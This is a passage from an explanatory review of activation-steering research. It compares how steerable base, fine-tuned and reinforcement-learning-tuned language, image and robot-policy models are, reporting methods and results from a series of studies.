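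Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer that the vector promoted. Most of the fine-tuning examples for detection included an added vector, so the models may have learned to write coherently despite one. Fine-tuning also lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, which complicates the comparison because a model with less knowledge may be easier to steer away from a correct answer.

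### Is the base model unsteerable, or is it bad at the test?

The base model's zero in Clark's table probably reflects the test more than the model's geometry. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the same base model, Olmo 3 7B, towards malice and sycophancy by giving it stories to continue instead of questions to answer. Heidari and colleagues also changed its responses with a vector. All ten base models in Wang and colleagues' comparison responded to interventions on repetition, which a model can produce without following any instruction.

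Clark suggests that the base model failed because it can't follow instructions. It may still have managed the answer format. Clark reports a probability mass of 0.90 for the steered base model and 0.99 or 1.00 for the later versions. If this is the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", as it appears to be, the base model nearly always answered in the right format. But neither steering nor a prompt about honesty changed any of its answers to the honesty questions. A model whose choice of "Yes" or "No" depended little on the dilemma would produce the same result.

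The training examples may also suit base models badly. A chat model treats "You are honest" as an instruction about how to behave, but a base model treats it as a sentence in a document, and the text that follows need not be honest. The difference between the base model's activations on the "honest" and "dishonest" prompts might then represent little more than those words, and an adapter trained on it would have nothing useful to strengthen.

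A base model may encode information about an added vector but be unable to use it to answer a yes-or-no question, so testing with such a question can miss it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could detect a vector that the researchers had sometimes added. The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes about 40 per cent of the time whether or not one had been added. But Rubin and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 32B could usually pick out which of nine sentences contained an added vector.

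For that question, preference tuning changed the result. In Olmo 3.1 32B, a close relative, the model after supervised fine-tuning claimed to detect a vector more often when there was none than when there was one. After preference tuning, it almost never made a false claim and still detected some of the real vectors. Macar and colleagues reproduced this by training the supervised model on 5,000 pairs of better and worse responses, after which its rate of correct detections was 14 percentage points higher than its rate of false ones. When they trained it only on the better responses, the false rate was higher by about the same margin. Preference tuning can therefore change how a model reports an added vector, even though it barely rotated the direction that Heidari and colleagues studied.

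The case against a geometric explanation is weaker for honesty than for other traits, because none of the studies that successfully steered the Olmo 3 base model tried to make it honest. Other model families provide indirect evidence. Inference-time intervention made the original LLaMA 7B more truthful, though it helped the instruction-tuned Alpaca more, and Du and colleagues found a similar truth direction in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Researchers could test Olmo 3 directly by rewriting Clark's dilemmas as stories about honest and dishonest characters, and using these stories for both the training pairs and the test. If the base model still didn't respond after several training runs, its geometry would become the more likely explanation.

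## Can steering supply what training left out?

Steering mostly brings out abilities that a model learned in training, but a steering vector can also carry some information of its own. If steering fails, the model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but no fixed direction that brings it out, or the researchers may not have found a direction that works. For example, Crystal's early checkpoints could express anger when prompted but not when steered. They had the ability, but it is unclear whether they had a usable direction.

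One way to test this is to take a model as it was before reinforcement learning improved it, steer it with a few fixed vectors, and measure how much of the improvement they reproduce.

### Reproducing reinforcement learning with fixed vectors

Reinforcement learning can make an image model better at spelling requested words or drawing the right objects. The right picture is different for every prompt, so we might expect this to require changes that depend on the prompt. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested whether constant vectors would be enough. They took eight public image and video models tuned by reinforcement learning, froze the base model of each, and fitted vectors to it:

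1. Generate pictures with the tuned model and add noise to them.
2. Give each noisy picture and its prompt to the tuned model and to the base model with vectors added.
3. Compare the two models' velocities, the predictions that determine how the picture changes at each denoising step.
4. Adjust the vectors to reduce the squared difference, and repeat.

The fitting does not use the reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gets 188 vectors containing about 289,000 numbers in total. The vectors differ between layers, between image and text tokens, between early and late steps, and between predictions with and without the prompt, but they are the same for every prompt.

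The table shows what percentage of the tuned model's gain in reward each method recovered. "Average change" means adding the average difference between the tuned and base models' activations, much as CAA does with two sets of examples.

| Model and reward | Average change | Fitted vectors | Adapter of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, human preference | 61.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
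| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, spelling | 21.5 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, correct objects | 12.2 | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Wan2.1 1.3B, video preference | 59.3 | 111.9 | 69.7 |
| Wan2.2 5B, visual puzzles | 60.8 | 89.8 | 82.1 |

Fitted vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 per cent in the other three image models. The adapter is a LoRA, which adds a small trained matrix to some of the weight matrices, so its effect depends on the input. The adapter and the vectors differed clearly only in Wan2.1, where the vectors did better.

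The vectors can recover more than 100 per cent because they approximate the tuned model's predictions, and their errors can raise the reward as well as lower it. They recovered 87.5 per cent for motion and 79.4 per cent for agreement with the prompt, two other qualities rewarded in Wan2.1's training, though both figures have wide margins of error.

The same vectors can help with different prompts because the frozen layers still process each prompt. When Meral and colleagues made the image tokens in Stable Diffusion 3.5's attention layers attend to text tokens from the unsteered model instead of the steered one, only 20.5 per cent of the gain in spelling remained.

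The vectors don't appear to store the spellings. With vectors fitted on 64 prompts, the model spelled the words in new prompts as well as it did with vectors fitted on 10,000. The base model could also already do some of the hardest tasks, but not reliably. On prompts about objects where it had failed all three attempts, it succeeded in 14.9 per cent of fourth attempts. The vectors raised this to about 78 per cent, and the tuned model reached 79.

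Meral and colleagues also trained vectors directly on the reward, starting from zero. These vectors achieved 104.6 per cent of the tuned model's gain in spelling and 103.6 per cent of its gain in human preference.

### A face the model has never seen

The vectors did less well when fine-tuning had taught the model a new subject. Meral and colleagues used other image models to create ten pictures each of six fictional people, to be sure that the subjects were new. For each person, they trained an adapter on FLUX Dev with DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes an image model on a few pictures of one subject. They then fitted vectors to reproduce the adapter's effect.

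The vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the gain in facial-similarity score, while an adapter of the same size recovered 81 to 91 per cent. The pictures made with the vectors showed a different person with the right general appearance.

FLUX Dev could not have learned these faces in pretraining, so the vectors must have supplied the likeness. In this sense, steering can add something that training left out. But the model could already draw faces, so the vectors only had to specify a particular one.

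Meral and colleagues contrast this result, from supervised fine-tuning, with their results for reinforcement learning. The two sets of results differ in what the model had to learn as well as in the training method, because none of the eight tuned models had to learn a new subject. Rewarding a model for drawing one of the fictional people would separate the effects of these two differences.

### Training vectors to reason

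In language models, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors with a reward for solving mathematics problems. They froze the model and added one vector after each layer, starting from zero. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training made the better ones more likely according to their advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward for that problem

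If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

Qwen2.5-Math 7B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 14.3 to 42.9 per cent with the vectors, and to 43.8 per cent when the researchers trained all the weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's rose from 11.7 to 25.8 per cent with the vectors and to 26.4 per cent with full training. The vectors produced about 97 per cent of full training's gain in Qwen and 96 per cent in Llama.

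Much of this gain did not require learning to reason. The starting scores come from sampling each token according to its probability. When the untrained models always chose the most likely token instead, they scored 24.8 per cent (Qwen) and 21.5 per cent (Llama). This change alone gave more than a third of the vectors' gain in Qwen and more than two thirds in Llama.

The first word of the answer mattered too. A single vector in Qwen's last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training, mainly by making answers start with "To". Without the vector, adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

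The required answer format can make a base model look less able than it is. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used vectors to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.6 to 73.8 per cent. Its scoring accepted only answers written inside a particular formatting command. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gave the same base model a different prompt, used a language model to grade the answers, and measured 51.9 per cent accuracy. Much of the rise from 0.6 per cent was therefore probably due to format.

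The earlier paper takes its results as evidence that the base models already had the reasoning skills. This inference assumes that a vector can only strengthen features a network already has. The fictional faces are evidence against that assumption, and so are the random strings that Subramani and colleagues stored in single vectors.

The argument is stronger when training adds less information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, which set the strengths of fixed random changes to the weights. The numbers take up 26 bytes, enough for about four words of text, but they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. A method for solving word problems can't fit into 26 bytes, so it must have been in the frozen model. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions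 raised accuracy to only 83 per cent.

This method changes weights instead of activations. The 15-point gain may also be partly due to format, since the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2 per cent in another set-up. Morris and colleagues needed to train fewer parameters in Qwen than in Llama to get the same performance. They suggest that Qwen may have trained on similar problems in pretraining. If so, its training history would partly explain why such a small change was enough.

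### Do the vectors transfer to related models?

Sinii and colleagues also moved trained vectors between models of the same family and size. The table shows the resulting accuracy gain as a percentage of the gain the receiving model gets from its own vectors. Negative numbers mean accuracy fell.

| Model receiving the vectors | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from mathematics |
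|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 100 | 38 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruct | 94 | 100 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 36 | 21 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 100 | 36 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 55 | 100 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 32 | 5 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 100 | 28 | none exists |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 74 | 100 | none exists |

Most of the transferred vectors helped, so some useful directions seem to survive further training. In all three families, vectors from the base model worked better in the instruct model than the other way round. One possible reason is that the base model has more to learn, and the instruct model's vectors may leave out things that the instruct model can already do and the base model can't. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, starts at 0.5 per cent accuracy, while its instruct version starts at 13.4 per cent.

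Some shares in the table represent very small changes. The instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B scores 35.8 per cent without vectors and 38.9 with its own, so a share of −34 per cent is a loss of about one percentage point.

The Llama result depends on the chat template. With the template used for the table, the base model's vectors raised the instruct model's accuracy from 3.3 to 17.0 per cent. With a different template, the instruct model started at 11.8 per cent and scored 11.7 with the same vectors. Its own vectors raised it to 26.1 per cent. The apparent transfer from the base model may therefore have been mostly a correction for an unsuitable template.

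### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff and colleagues steered base models with help from reasoning models:

1. Sort the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. Run the base model on the same text and find the tokens where the two models would continue differently.
3. Train a vector for each category, and a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at those points.
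4. Let the base model write an answer. Wherever the two models disagree on the next token, use the reasoning model's activation to pick a category, and add that category's vector to the base model.

The steered base models recovered 76 per cent of the accuracy gap on average when the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement learning alone. The paper reports 11 per cent for models distilled from another model's written reasoning. In its detailed results, however, the four distilled models average about 8 per cent, and the figure is 11 only if the average includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

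The improvement depended on the direction of the vectors. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap, but random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

From this, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. In an earlier version (October 2025) that covered fewer models, they reported recovering up to 91 per cent of the gap and applied the first conclusion to reasoning models in general.

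In these experiments, the reasoning model runs alongside the base model and determines when to apply each vector, so the base model does not reason entirely on its own. With models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Those may be where the choice of next step matters most, so the results show that the base model can carry out the steps but not that it can select them.

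### What does a failed search show?

Three of the reasoning models share a base model, Qwen2.5 32B, which makes it possible to compare different vectors in the same weights. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Source of the vectors | GSM8K, base → steered | MATH500, base → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B (reinforcement learning) | 69.5 → 95.5 | 61.1 → 81.8 |
| R1-Distill 32B (distillation) | 69.4 → 78.4 | 61.0 → 66.4 |
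| QwQ-32B (both) | 69.7 → 77.9 | 60.9 → 66.3 |

The vectors from Open-Reasoner-Zero show that the base model could solve most of the remaining GSM8K problems with the right help. Researchers who tried only the distilled model's vectors might have concluded that the base model lacked this ability. The distilled model may still use ways of reasoning that the base model doesn't have. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery could instead come from limitations in how they trained the vectors.

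In the image results, the simpler method of using the average change also fell short, recovering only 12.2 per cent of the gain in drawing correct objects, while fitted vectors recovered 95.9 per cent in the same frozen model. A study that tried only averaging would have missed a direction that exists. Most of the comparisons between models in earlier sections relied on averages, so they may have missed such directions too.

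Successful steering is more informative than failure, but it doesn't identify a unique direction. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors for spelling from two different starting points, and the resulting vectors worked almost equally well even though their cosine similarity was only 0.33. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a proof that different vectors at one layer can have the same effect on behaviour, to a first approximation.

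Successful steering also doesn't mean that the model would ever enter the steered state by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, a steered activation almost never matches one that any prompt could produce. This is a limited result, because even a tiny push will almost always land between the separate points that prompts produce in a continuous space.

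Researchers need more evidence than failed steering to show that a model lacks an ability. They can prompt the model in several ways, give it examples and sample many answers. If it sometimes succeeds, as the image model did in 14.9 per cent of its fourth attempts, the ability isn't missing. If steering still fails after a careful search, the model may have the ability but no usable fixed direction for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists possible reasons, such as a direction that changes with the context or a representation that isn't linear.

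An adapter can help test this explanation because its effect can vary with the input. The smallest kind, a rank-1 LoRA, adds a fixed direction to a layer's output with a strength that depends on the input. Ward, Riechers and Shai used one on Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the reasoning performance achieved by training all the weights. If an adapter succeeds where a vector of the same size fails, the ability probably needs an adjustment that varies with the input. On the fictional faces, the adapter recovered 8 to 14 percentage points more than the vectors but still didn't match DreamBooth, so varying the adjustment closes only part of the gap between the vectors and DreamBooth.

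## Is the best-performing robot policy also the easiest to steer?

The robot policy that performs best by itself is not always the easiest to steer. (A policy is a model that turns camera images and other readings into movements.) In *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one pretrained policy in five ways, then trained a small controller to steer each version. On one of their two tasks, the versions that succeeded more often before steering tended to succeed less often after it. Because all five versions shared the same starting weights and demonstrations, the comparison is better controlled than one between models from different developers.

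### Steering by choosing the noise

Many robot policies generate movements much as diffusion models generate images, by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, control such a policy through its starting noise:

1. Freeze the policy, and run it so that the same observation and the same noise always give the same movement.
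2. Let a small second network, the controller, look at the current observation and choose the noise.
3. Have the policy turn that noise into a short sequence of movements, and let the robot carry them out.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the controller favour noise that leads to success.

On a real robot arm, this raised success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 out of 10 attempts to 9 out of 10 after about 40 practice episodes.

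Unlike a steering vector, the controller changes the policy's noise input rather than its activations, and it selects new noise for each observation. It can only produce movements that the frozen policy already generates for some noise input.

A policy's success rate before steering can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do after steering. Suppose one policy succeeds with a tenth of all possible noise, wherever the object is. Its success rate is 10 per cent without steering, but a controller that always chose the right noise would raise it to 100 per cent. A second policy ignores the noise and succeeds for eight of ten object positions. Its success rate is 80 per cent, and no choice of noise can improve it.

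### Five ways to fine-tune the same model

Kuramshin and colleagues used π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Its larger part, a pretrained vision-language model, processes images and instructions. A smaller part, the action module, turns noise into movements. Most robots in such models' pretraining data have two-finger grippers, but the researchers wanted π0.5 to control a hand with 16 joints. In simulation, they recorded 56 demonstrations of pressing a button on a coffee machine and 33 of screwing in a light bulb.

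The five recipes trained different weights. One trained only the action module, another also trained the vision encoder (the part that processes images), and a third trained everything. The other two trained the vision encoder and used LoRA adapters. One applied LoRA to both the language model and the action module, and the other applied it only to the language model and trained the action module in full.

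For each recipe and task, the researchers steered four checkpoints, training three separate controllers for each checkpoint. The controllers practised with the lamp or coffee machine in two positions. The researchers also tested them with the object in two positions outside that range. The table shows success rates in per cent at one late checkpoint for each task. "Before" is the success rate in the practised positions without steering.

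| Weights trained | Bulb, 8,000 steps: before | After | After, new positions | Coffee, 18,000 steps: before | After | After, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action module only | 12 | 100 | 88 | 20 | 95 | 90 |
| Action module and vision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 78 | 43 |
| Everything | 0 | 33 | 0 | 48 | 81 | 20 |
| LoRA on language and action | 24 | 17 | 0 | 66 | 55 | 7 |
| LoRA on language only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 82 | 34 |

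Training only the action module gave 95 to 100 per cent success after steering in the practised positions, at every checkpoint of both tasks. It was the only recipe to do so, although its success rate before steering never exceeded 32 per cent.

Developers usually pick the checkpoint that succeeds most often without steering. On the coffee task, that is the last one in the table, at 88 per cent. With steering, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the practised positions and 34 per cent in new ones. The earliest checkpoint with only the action module trained started at 32 per cent, but steering raised it to 100 per cent in the practised positions and 94 per cent in new ones. On the bulb task, success before steering had no significant positive correlation with success after it. The checkpoint developers would usually pick started at 50 per cent, stayed at 50 per cent with steering, and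 failed every time in new positions.

The recipes differed much less early in fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps on the bulb task, all five reached 100 per cent in the practised positions and between 63 and 98 per cent in new ones. Performance in new positions fell with further fine-tuning, and even the best recipe dropped to 45 per cent after 16,000 steps.

### Is the recipe really the cause?

The number of trained weights doesn't explain the differences. Training the action module alone changes 430 million weights and gave the best results, while the first LoRA recipe changes 468 million and gave some of the worst. Changing the pretrained vision-language model seems to cause the harm, perhaps because training on a few dozen demonstrations narrows what it can represent. But the LoRA adapters also had a learning rate ten times that of the other weights, which may partly explain their poor results.

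Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a small policy for 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 passes through its demonstrations, and could steer all three versions about equally well. The 8,000-step bulb checkpoints made only about eight passes through their demonstrations, so repetition alone can't explain why most of them failed. The small policy had no pretrained vision-language model to damage, which would make it more like the recipe that trained only the action module. However, the test covered only one simulated task.

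Kuramshin and colleagues fine-tuned the model only once with each recipe, so they can't tell how much results vary between fine-tuning runs. The controllers seem to have varied a lot. Several averages are close to a third or two thirds, as they would be if one or two of the three controllers learned the task and the rest failed completely.

The controller's design may also have limited how much steering helped some versions. The controller chose 32 noise values between −1 and 1 and repeated them for every movement in a sequence, but the model had trained on noise in which about 10 of every 32 values fall outside that range. This could explain why the first LoRA recipe's last coffee checkpoint succeeded 76 per cent of the time with random noise repeated in the same way, but only 55 per cent with noise chosen by the controllers. A controller with a wider range might have done better.

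The study used only simulation, and some of the early successes would probably not carry over to a real robot. At the earliest bulb checkpoint, the steered hand turned the bulb with its palm instead of grasping it, and the simulator counted this as success. By 16,000 steps, the hand grasped and twisted the bulb properly. The researchers therefore suggest steering the earliest checkpoint that visibly performs the intended skill.

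### Training data that helps only after steering

Tests on a real robot hand also show that training can make a policy easier to steer without making it better on its own. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained policies on real demonstrations and controllers for them in simulation, then used both on the real hand. Over eight tasks, average success rose from 38 to 79 per cent when the controller chose only the noise, and to 90 per cent with their main method, SCORE, in which the controller can also adjust each movement slightly.

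They then varied the demonstrations for picking up a small cube. Two policies were trained on the same 70 good demonstrations. The first also got 40 more good ones, while the second got 40 in which the operator missed, dropped or disturbed the cube and then recovered. The two policies did about equally well without steering. When steered with SCORE, the first succeeded 40 per cent of the time and the second 100 per cent, presumably because only the second had learned how to try again.

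Another test added 10 recordings of the hand reaching towards the cube on the left of the table without grasping it. The original 40 demonstrations all came from the right. Success without steering did not change, but success with SCORE rose from 30 to 64 per cent. This comparison is less controlled because the second policy had more data. In both tests SCORE could also adjust the movements, so the gains don't come from control of the noise alone.

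A policy trained on more varied tasks can start out worse and still perform better after steering. Before steering, a policy trained on three tasks together picked up the cube in 25 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for a policy trained on the cube alone. After steering, both succeeded every time in the usual positions, but over a wider area the policy trained on three tasks succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and the other in 55 per cent.

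Steering can't produce a movement that is missing from the policy. In one experiment, the task was to pick up a carrot, which requires a precise pinch. A policy trained to grasp bottles sometimes pinched the bottle's neck, and steering raised its success with the carrot to 67 per cent. A policy trained to grasp cups never pinched, and steering failed to make it pick up the carrot.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, changed the training objective and kept the data the same. Ordinary imitation training can give an action no chance at all if it never appears in the demonstrations. In the simplest version of their theory, the policy instead gives each action the probability

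(times demonstrated + 1) ÷ (total demonstrations + number of possible actions)

Suppose there are two possible actions in a situation, and all three demonstrations use the first. Ordinary imitation gives the second action a probability of 0, and the new rule gives it 1/5. After 300 such demonstrations, the new rule gives it only 1/302. The policy therefore leaves more probability for undemonstrated actions where it has few demonstrations, and copies the demonstrator closely where it has many. For real policies, the method approximates this rule by adding noise to the demonstrated movements, with more noise where an ensemble of simpler models disagrees.

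Without steering, average success on 16 simulated kitchen tasks was 22.2 per cent with ordinary training and 23.5 per cent with the new method. The difference was much larger once the researchers controlled the starting noise. In one kitchen, practice worked with the new policy but failed with the ordinary one. On two simpler tasks outside the kitchen, the new policy reached 75 per cent success with about half as much practice. Because the data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the training objective can affect how easy a policy is to steer.

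### Steering the activations instead

A policy that responds badly to chosen noise might still respond to a change in its activations. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer a policy with a filter built from its own successes and failures. They run the policy 15 times on a task, record the activations at one layer, and find the directions along which the activations vary in successful and in failed attempts. The filter C keeps directions that matter in successes but not in failures, and shrinks the rest:

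h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

Here β is the strength. Suppose a filter built only from successes would keep 0.9 of one direction, and one built only from failures would keep 0.1. The combined filter keeps 0.82 of that direction. If both would keep 0.9 of a second direction, that direction doesn't distinguish success from failure, and the combined filter keeps only 0.10 of it. At β = 0.1, the activation shrinks by about 2 per cent along the first direction and 9 per cent along the second. This change depends on the activation, unlike the fixed shift from a steering vector.

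Miao and colleagues tested COAST on Diffusion Policy, a robot policy without a pretrained vision-language model, at five checkpoints between 300 and 1,500 passes through its training data. COAST raised average success at all five. On the six kitchen tasks with results at every checkpoint, it raised average success from 32 to 41 per cent at the first checkpoint and from 36 to 53 per cent at the last. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers report the best result from a search over settings. Even so, success fell slightly in 3 of the 34 combinations of task and checkpoint.

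These results are compatible with those of Kuramshin and colleagues. The five checkpoints come from a single run of one recipe, and the best recipe for π0.5 also stayed steerable in the practised positions throughout fine-tuning. It is also easier for steering to improve a checkpoint than to bring it to a high success rate. On the coffee task, steering improved every checkpoint of the fully fine-tuned model in the practised positions, but the last one reached only 81 per cent. Olmo 3 showed a similar mismatch between expressing a trait on request and responding to steering during pretraining.

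Choosing the noise works only if the policy's movements change usefully with the noise, while COAST requires activations that differ between successful and failed attempts. The policy in the earlier example, whose movements don't depend on its noise, could still meet COAST's requirement.

COAST also worked on π0.5, raising its average success on ten household tasks from 43 to 80 per cent, while CAA raised it only to 47. But fully trained versions of π0.5 rarely failed on these tasks, so Miao and colleagues used a checkpoint from 2,000 steps into a 30,000-step fine-tuning run. At that stage of training on the bulb task, all five of Kuramshin and colleagues' recipes still produced policies easy to steer. Trying COAST on Kuramshin and colleagues' late checkpoints would show whether those policies had become hard to steer in general or only by changing their starting noise.
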